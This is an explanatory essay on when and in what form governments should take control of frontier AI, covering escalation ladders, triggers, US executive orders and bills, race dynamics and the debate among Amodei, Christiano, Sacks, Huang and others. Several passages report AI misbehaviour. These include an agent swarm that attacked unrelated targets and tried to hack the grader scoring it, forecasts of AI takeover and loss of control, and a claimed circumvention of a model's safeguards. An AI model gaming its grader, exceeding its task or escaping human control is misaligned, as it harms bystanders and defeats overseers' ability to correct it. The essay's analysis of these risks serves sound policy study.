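# When governments should take charge of advanced AI: the argument, the triggers and the forms of public control

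## What government stewardship of advanced AI means

Government stewardship of advanced AI means that a government takes lasting responsibility for how companies develop the most capable AI systems and how people use them. It can range from reviewing a private company's test results to owning the company outright. Most people who favour it accept that private firms may develop AI up to some point, but think the government must step in once the systems could threaten human survival or the security of whole states. They disagree about where that point lies and what a government should do when AI reaches it.

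### Frontier models and existential-level capability

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. General capability means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, explaining a contract and helping plan a chemistry experiment, while a chess program or a face-recognition system does only one. The maker of a frontier model is called a frontier developer or, in everyday usage, an AI lab. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX. China's developers are concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou.

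A developer trains such a model by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a theft or publication is hard to undo. Training also takes so much arithmetic that outsiders can estimate the total number of operations, called training compute. This total is written as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

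"Frontier AI" is an awkward term to use in a statute because a model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant by it. Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI therefore have to write their own test for which models count.

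Existential-level capability is an ability that could contribute to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the AI's own actions. Misuse is the easier half to picture. Someone uses a model to design a pathogen, or to attack the systems that keep hospitals and power grids running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that models could hand over the practical know-how that biologists normally acquire over years in a laboratory. On the cyber side, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the general public in 2026 because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. (Anthropic sells its models, and a claim that one of them is dangerously capable is also a claim that it is good.)

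Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. This can happen even if no one uses the system maliciously.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with progressively less human work. It is not harmful in itself, but a model's abilities could quickly outgrow the tests and institutions that people built for its predecessor. In mid-2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* said recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. It also conceded that the term has no clear definition and that the change would not arrive as a single event, the way the first nuclear test did. This makes it hard to tie a government's duties to recursive self-improvement.

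Many dangerous abilities fall short of this level. A model that finds flaws in banking software, for example, could do enormous damage without threatening human extinction. The distinction matters because the US government's formal interest has so far been mostly in cyber capability, while much of the argument for stewardship rests on the risks of extinction and loss of control.

### Whether, when and in what form

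Debates about government and AI conflate whether a government should be involved at all, when it should act, and what form its involvement should take. Someone who wants the government to "take over AI" may mean a testing requirement next month or public ownership after a catastrophe, and an argument for one does little to support the other. People often present objections to state ownership as objections to any involvement. People make the opposite mistake just as often when they treat evidence that AI is dangerous as evidence that officials would handle it better.

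How much evidence a government needs before it acts depends on the form of control it chooses. A reporting rule needs less evidence than a takeover because it does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and legislators can repeal it. It may also produce evidence for a later decision about stronger controls.

The purpose of government control can also cause confusion, because a government can take charge of AI in order to use it more freely. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work, but not mass surveillance of Americans at home or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than the company did and reportedly pushed back. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as one over who defines the boundaries of safe use, which seems right.

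### The ladder of involvement

A government can acquire control of advanced AI one power at a time, although the word "nationalization" suggests a single act. The powers that matter in practice are holding the model, releasing it, deciding who gets access and making the final decision. The Cairo Review describes an escalation that can usefully be divided into four stages.

On the lowest rung, visibility, the government learns what companies are building but leaves the decisions to them. Its tools include reporting duties, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Embedded evaluators can provide much deeper visibility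 than reports. They are outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, so they can see things the company did not think to write down.

Under conditional permission, the next rung, a company may start a training run, release a model or serve certain customers only if officials agree. For example, the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company could earn such approval with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. No US statute required this kind of permission in 2026, although in June the government directed Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model.

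Under operational integration, the state supervises AI companies and is also a privileged user of their models. The companies develop classified versions of their models, work in secure facilities and give the government priority, and the government may direct chips and electricity to them. Press reports in June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

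Ownership is the fullest form of government control. American frontier AI developers remained in private hands in 2026, but the US government has taken stakes in companies in other industries. It took a majority stake in the carmaker General Motors in 2009 and has since bought a smaller one in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs.

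The Cairo Review expects Washington to move up these levels of control roughly in order, and to consider outright nationalization only if the lower ones fall short or there is a crisis. Events so far have been less orderly, with American intelligence officers working with a frontier model before Congress had given anyone the power to approve or refuse its release. More control also doesn't necessarily mean more safety. A government that owned a lab could still race a rival state, and might find it easier to do so in secret.

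### Total and soft nationalization

In total nationalization, the traditional kind, a government takes full ownership and control of a private company or industry. In soft nationalization, the state gains increasing control over private AI companies through rules, contracts and access rights, without taking ownership. A government can do this through many separate measures and apply each one lightly or heavily.

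| Area | Light | Heavier | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring data and incident reports | Inspections and early access to models | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and large clusters | Caps on what one project may use | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on foreign travel | Employment by the state, at the extreme by conscription |
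| Customers | A list of major customers | Government approval of important contracts | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Shares | A minority stake | A "golden share" with a veto over major decisions | A majority or a full buyout |

Several of these have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and defence contractors already work under security clearance rules. The last row falls slightly outside the definition, because a minority stake is a form of ownership. It still leaves the company in private hands, whereas a full buyout is total nationalization.

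Thinking in terms of levers is useful mainly because a government can combine them to suit its concerns. It can require clearances and tighter security to prevent theft without restricting the product, or restrict customers to prevent a dangerous release while leaving research alone. The Cairo Review expects the American arrangement to resemble the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis, because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

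The same essay describes soft nationalization as already underway in the United States. Whether that is true depends on how broadly the term is defined. Banks regularly report to their supervisors, yet few people would call them even softly nationalized. The term is more informative if it covers only controls that move decisions out of the company. By that standard, the restriction on Fable 5 is stronger evidence of soft nationalization than reporting requirements, however numerous.

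### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts or widens government involvement when it is met. It links the timing of that involvement to its form. A complete trigger has five parts.

The indicator is what somebody measures, such as training compute, a score on a test of biological knowledge, an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the damage from an incident, or a model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The threshold is the value at which the trigger is met, for instance 10^26 operations or a time horizon of one week. A judge must decide whether the measurement is sound and whether the model has crossed the threshold. The response might be an inspection, a ban on release, or pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities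 advance, without necessarily stopping them. The way back sets out how the response ends, through an appeal, an expiry date or proof that the developer has fixed the problem.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four of the five elements. Its indicator is a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, which the agencies had 60 days to develop. Its threshold, which they also had to determine, is the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The judge is the director of the NSA, who consults White House and cybersecurity officials. The response is mild and voluntary. A developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly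 declines to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It lacks the fifth element, a way back, because no clause describes how a model would lose the designation.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed to a related weakness in the order, which defines no standard for the designation and sets no deadline for the government's answer. Developers also learn the results of the assessment only "as appropriate". With these gaps, they can do little to contest a designation. While the process is voluntary, a mistaken designation does a company little harm. If Congress later tied a release ban to the designation, the lack of a standard and of an appeal would become serious defects.

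The order's timing leaves another gap. The 30-day period comes just before a planned release to partners, so it would never begin for a model that a company kept for its own researchers. Yet recursive self-improvement would take place inside the company, among unreleased models.

Thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still grew worse at keeping computing power from American adversaries. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this "governance misspecification", in which the law regulates a proxy for the real concern and the proxy becomes less accurate over time.

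Companies already apply triggers to themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, requires stronger controls when a model reaches high capability in cyber operations, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model has done so. Other conditions might push a government to act even though no rule mentions them. The Cairo Review lists four for Washington: a model that crosses a widely recognised capability threshold, a major training run that regulators discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. These are forecasts of political pressure, and turning one into a trigger would mean specifying beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, for example, who decides, and what the government may then do.

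### The United States in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the United States still relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. These included the June order and a September White House accord, whose six corporate signatories had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. No law enforced that pledge, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In practice, the arrangements may have been a little less than voluntary. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives had come to believe that officials expected early access to new models whether or not a rule required it, and Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described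 a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By December three substantial bills had been proposed, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, went furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

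## Why public authority should step in, and the case against

All three bills before Congress would let officials block a private company's AI model, a power the US government does not normally hold over software. The argument for giving it that power has five premises.

1. Some AI systems could cause harm far beyond what their maker could pay for.
2. Competition pushes each company to take more risk than it would choose alone.
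3. Only a state can bind all the competitors, keep the technology away from thieves and use coercion legitimately.
4. Decisions that endanger everyone need the public's consent.
5. These reasons become decisive near existential-level capability, and not for ordinary software.

If all five premises hold, a government should take responsibility for AI as it approaches that level, but they don't imply that the government should own the companies. Someone who accepts only the premise about harm too large to pay for has a reason to demand compulsory insurance, but perhaps nothing more.

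### Harm that no company could pay for

A company that sells faulty software may have to pay damages or may lose customers, so it has a financial reason to take care. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and a training run carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A manager who considers only money would spend no more than that on prevention, a twentieth of what the danger would justify. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance would help a little, although insurers' capital is also finite. The threat of damages cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would survive to bring a claim.

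Real damage estimates are scarce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company as rich as Google might survive that bill, so the figure alone doesn't prove that liability would fail. The argument that it would fail is stronger for damage above that level, which Amodei expects if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

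David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks ordinary law is enough. He argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that they should stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Europe also relies on liability. From 9 December 2026 its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

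For damage that a company can pay for, Sacks may well be right, because courts don't have to predict each failure in advance. But under liability a company pays only after the harm, and only up to the value of its assets. A government could use both liability and approval, though it would then have to deal with Sacks's good but narrower complaint that a company might cite its official approval in court as a defence.

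### The warnings of late 2026

The premise about unpayable harm needs evidence that such harm could happen. Paul Christiano gave the starkest warning when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). Christiano pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

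If development continued as fast as possible, he put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would lower it by sharply slowing development. A week later, speaking as a private citizen on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thought that no single current method had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).

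These numbers are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against. Christiano was influenced partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results show how capable the systems have become, but not how they would use that capability. Still, the case for public authority doesn't depend on his being exactly right. If he were ten times too pessimistic, the risk would be about 1% a year, which no regulator would accept from an airliner or a nuclear reactor. His board seat doesn't obviously explain the warning either, since he also said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, which would be unlikely to suit OpenAI.

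Amodei had seen little sense in earlier proposals to pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In September, he gave two reasons why he now favored slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He argued that this progress, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

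The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears a swarm that is just as misaligned but much more capable.

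The incident is better evidence than any forecast because it actually happened, and it shows that a group of agents can pursue harmful aims without instructions. A more capable group might not behave as badly, though, if better training removed the fault. Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, although he acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

### How a race makes careful companies less careful

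Two companies, A and B, are competing to sell the next generation of AI. The market is worth 100 in profit. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one cuts its safety work, it moves faster and gets 80, while the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% when both are careful, and it rises by ten percentage points for each company that cuts safety work. A catastrophe would cost each company 200, which covers its business and whatever value its managers put on their own survival. Each company's expected result is its profit minus the chance of catastrophe times 200.

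If both are careful, each can expect 50 − 4 = 46. If A alone cuts safety, A can expect 80 − 24 = 56 and B can expect 20 − 24 = −4. If both cut safety, each can expect 50 − 44 = 6.

| | B stays careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A stays careful | A 46, B 46 | A −4, B 56 |
| A cuts safety | A 56, B −4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 56 by cutting safety and 46 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 6 by cutting it too and −4 by being careful. A does better by cutting safety in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. So both cut safety, even if neither is reckless or stupid. Each gets 6 when both could have had 46, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 22%.

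The result depends on how much each company would lose in a catastrophe. Cutting safety brings a company 30 in extra profit but adds ten points of risk, so it pays only if that loss is below 300. Above 300, each company would stay careful whatever its rival did. A fine can have the same effect. Cutting safety brings each company a net gain of 10, whatever its rival does, so a fine slightly above 10 would stop both. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 20.

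The companies might also maintain safety without a fine if they faced the same choice repeatedly, because each could punish the other's cheating by cutting safety from then on. With these numbers, the threat deters cheating as long as each company values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. It fails if cheating is hard to detect, or if one company expects to win a lead that ends the contest, as recursive self-improvement might allow.

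Even if both companies kept their truce perfectly, they would be counting only their own losses. Suppose a further precaution costs each company 5 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. It saves each company only 2 on average, so the two would agree to skip it. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world 100,000, the precaution is worth 1,000 to outsiders. A government that only helped the companies keep their agreement would not secure that benefit.

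The evidence that real developers behave like A and B comes largely from the developers themselves. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Companies caught in the example's trap would gladly say such things, but so would companies that wanted good publicity.

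Competition doesn't always defeat caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this amounts to a reward for being careful, and a reward of more than 10 would end the race just as a fine would. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). But Amodei still regards the race to the bottom as very real, and his account of the opposite pressure comes from the company that benefits from it.

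### What only a state can do

Sacks told the companies that asked for help in slowing down that they could just agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. In the same September remarks, reported by Constantin, he said they should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". Christiano was also fairly hopeful about agreement, and thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

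But an agreement between today's leading companies would not bind a newcomer, or a signatory that changed its mind. Rivals who jointly hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which is why Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination need government support. Sacks's suspicion of cartels strengthens the case for public authority, because if competitors should not decide among themselves how fast an industry moves, somebody who answers to the public has to. By November Amodei had concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A US law would still not be universal. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay co-written by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, points out that regulating AI in some countries is of little use if others leave it unregulated.

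The claim about secrecy is weaker. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Weak security matters for safety because a company that slowed down might give a thief time to overtake it using the stolen methods.

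All this shows that companies are bad at keeping secrets, but not that governments are good at it. The NSA lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A government does have intelligence on foreign spies, and it can vet staff and prosecute thieves, but it can provide this help to a private lab without taking over the lab's decisions.

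The state is hardest to replace when a company must be forced to comply. An outside evaluator can stop working with a company that ignores its advice, or publish a complaint, but a government can enter the building, demand the records and order the computers shut down. Companies and citizens have reason to accept this power only if the law limits it and a court can review its use.

### Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

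A company that trains a possibly uncontrollable AI endangers people who have never bought anything from it and may not know it exists, unlike mountaineers, who accept a risk that is mostly to themselves. Amodei concedes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Suleyman's essay adds that AI companies have something close to sovereign power over what the models can do and who may use them, although no election or social contract gave them that power.

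Consent can't be necessary for every risk, or nobody could drive a car. The usual justification for everyday risks is that they are small, that almost everyone both imposes and benefits from them, and that survivors can change the rules after an accident. People could not change the rules after an AI takeover, and the risk probably doesn't meet the other two conditions either. But delaying AI would also harm people without their consent. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some patients would die waiting for those cures.

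It is also unclear whose consent counts. Congress can speak for American voters, but an American company's mistake might kill people in Kenya or Peru. A government can also endanger its own citizens without asking them, particularly if it develops AI in secret. The need for consent is therefore a stronger argument for open decisions by a legislature than for government control in general. An unexplained order from the executive branch has little more public consent than a company's decision.

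### Why ordinary software is different

When a payroll program has a serious bug, its maker can usually pay for the damage. Customers can switch to a competitor, engineers can fix the bug, and people elsewhere are unaffected. Competition may still make the maker careless, but society can tolerate that and learn from the result. *The AI power paradox* similarly contrasts AI with cars and aircraft, whose worst failures are individual accidents, whereas the damage from AI has no obvious upper limit. If the harm might be irreversible, governments have to prevent the first disaster because they may not get a chance to learn from it.

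The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic accepted the central premise behind state control when it withheld Mythos, a general-purpose model, for being too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The premise is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The essay is right that Anthropic conceded Mythos needed special handling. But the company provided that handling itself, which an opponent of state control could cite as proof that companies can manage on their own. Even so, a less cautious rival with an equally capable model would be free to sell it.

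The reasons for public authority also strengthen gradually. Liability becomes less effective as possible damage grows, and companies are more tempted to race as the prize gets bigger. A model that could cripple a country's banks is an intermediate case, with a strong argument for inspection and a weaker one for anything drastic. The reasons become "decisive" only when the danger of leaving the decision to companies outweighs the harm that government control would do, which opponents of control believe would be large.

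### The cost to competition and innovation

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. He is responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reported talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about shares or profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships "soft", and rejects both as "AI socialism".

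Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas, most of which fail, and nobody can know beforehand which will succeed. He argues that a government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions people develop, so political judgement would replace experiment and the market would stagnate. He also says that the history of state control over communications technology shows dangers to speech and freedom. He would address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations.

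This is a serious argument against public ownership, and it may apply to safety as well as to products, since several independent companies are likely to try more ways of controlling AI than one state laboratory would. It is much weaker against a rule that every developer must pass a test. Aircraft makers and drug companies still compete and invent although they need official approval. Trial and error also depends on people surviving the errors. Thierer would have to show either that the danger from an AI system that might escape human control is small or that generally applicable regulations could contain it. His worry about freedom deserves more weight, because a government that controlled advanced AI could gain enormous power over its own citizens.

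### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of it. He argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb, especially if its whole product is a single family of models, but that they are unworkable for the many small, specialised models that businesses increasingly use. In September he had also attacked the choice of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an outside examiner. He wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and that a demand for the companies' own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

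An audit that costs $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Legislators can spare small companies this burden by exempting companies and models below a certain size. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

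A rule isn't wrong just because it would help Anthropic commercially. Large airlines can afford safety inspections more easily than small ones, but passengers still want the inspections. Sacks does give a good reason to check who pays the evaluators and who drafts the exemptions. His own alternative depends heavily on the companies' goodwill. In September he said that it was up to developers to make sure their technology was safe, and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

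### Huang on atomic bombs

Supporters of state control often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which no country leaves to the market. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Stanford class that the comparison was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family and loved ones, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He was talking about chips and export controls, because Amodei had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

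Huang is right that graphics cards, unlike bombs, are useful and harmless in almost everyone's hands, but stewardship would apply to the most capable models and the large clusters that train them. AI regulators have in mind something closer to the rules for uranium, which can fuel a power station or a weapon. Governments permit the first use and guard against the second. *The AI power paradox* also considers the nuclear comparison out of date, but its reasons count against Huang's position. AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than nuclear weapons, and private companies control them.

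More broadly, Huang thinks the danger is imaginary. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Revell, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, 2026). A few days later he called such fears a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, 2026). He prefers existing law to new AI rules and wants lawmakers to regulate products (Stanciuc, *Regulate the products*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so slower development or tighter export controls would probably cost it sales.

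Experiments have established neither Christiano's 10% nor zero, and zero is the stronger claim. Regulating products would also miss whatever goes wrong inside a company before it has a product to sell. Huang seems to accept that this can happen. He said that "we have to shut the labs down" if AI experiments are unsafe, and he mentioned civil and criminal liability for rogue agents (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). Shutting down an unwilling company takes a government, which would need a way to learn that the experiments were unsafe.

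### Whether governments have the skill

Suleyman made this objection in his 2023 essay. He argued that AI was so complex and advancing so quickly that governments would find it almost impossible to make relevant rules in reasonable time, and that they "neither understand nor control AI". European rules for the internet and social media had taken a decade or more. Senator Ted Cruz said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing". More recently, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

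The government's restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 did little to dispel the doubt. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or specifics, and that agencies, labs and cloud companies appeared to have improvised the decision process.

A government's lack of skill is a stronger argument against running a laboratory than against inspecting one. Officials who could never train a frontier model can still demand a safety case from its developer and refuse permission if the case is weak. *The AI power paradox* itself recommends putting the burden of proof on developers, and it recommends involving companies in making the rules because governments know too little to do it alone. But governments still need people who can recognise a bad safety case, and those people are expensive to hire. Governments also learn a task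 partly by being responsible for it, so if they wait until they are competent before taking responsibility, they may never become competent.

### Companies that set the terms of their own restraint

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, accepts that AI needs regulation and that Amodei believes what he says. But he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Sacks sees the same self-interest and concludes that the companies should not get the regulation they ask for, whereas Karpf concludes that public bodies should write tougher regulation without letting the industry shape it, and should hold companies liable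 for harm under existing laws.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines, while a voluntary evaluator has no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators' salaries. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an examiner earning a fifth of that would sooner or later apply for one, and an examiner who earned as much would depend on money from people invested in Anthropic. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

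Amodei's November essay partly answers this. It proposes legislation, and he suggested that the government have the authority to block training or releases, which goes beyond self-regulation. Supporters of the companies can fairly reply that nobody else knows the technology well enough to draft workable rules, so excluding the companies would produce bad rules. But a legislature can take evidence from an industry without letting it choose the examiners, the thresholds or the penalties. Karpf's point about salaries is harder to answer, because it applies to civil servants as much as to nonprofits, and a government that wants independent examiners will have to pay them far more than it usually pays anyone. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model presumably cost the company something, but Anthropic chose the delay and could have ended it at any time.

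## Acting too early and acting too late

People who agree that a government should eventually take charge of advanced AI can still disagree about when. A government that acts too early may write bad rules for dangers that never appear and slow down a useful technology, while one that acts too late may no longer be able to prevent the harm. Waiting for better information is also risky, because AI keeps advancing in the meantime.

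### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Smog and suburbs built around driving came later, when few voters would have given up their cars. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much, and advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse.

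Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or misbehave dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real danger. Disclosure rules would at least produce evidence, so Anthropic supported them in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, but he worried that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. His account shows that people can foresee the dilemma and still act too late. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because transparency is about the lightest regulation a company could ask for.

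The problem may be worse for AI than it was for cars. A country can still redesign its roads at great expense, but nobody can recall model weights that thieves have copied, and people who had lost control of an AI system might not be able to correct anything. Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, conclude that governments should build up their ability to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. This is good, if incomplete, advice, because a government can hire experts long before it knows what to forbid.

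### Smoke without an alarm

Waiting would be fairly safe if everyone could count on a clear warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nobody can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with about the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people are afraid of looking foolish. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out of the building because everyone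 knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, since experts could always explain away any particular advance.

Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases, though, and experts have also wrongly thought that many technologies, such as practical fusion power, were close.

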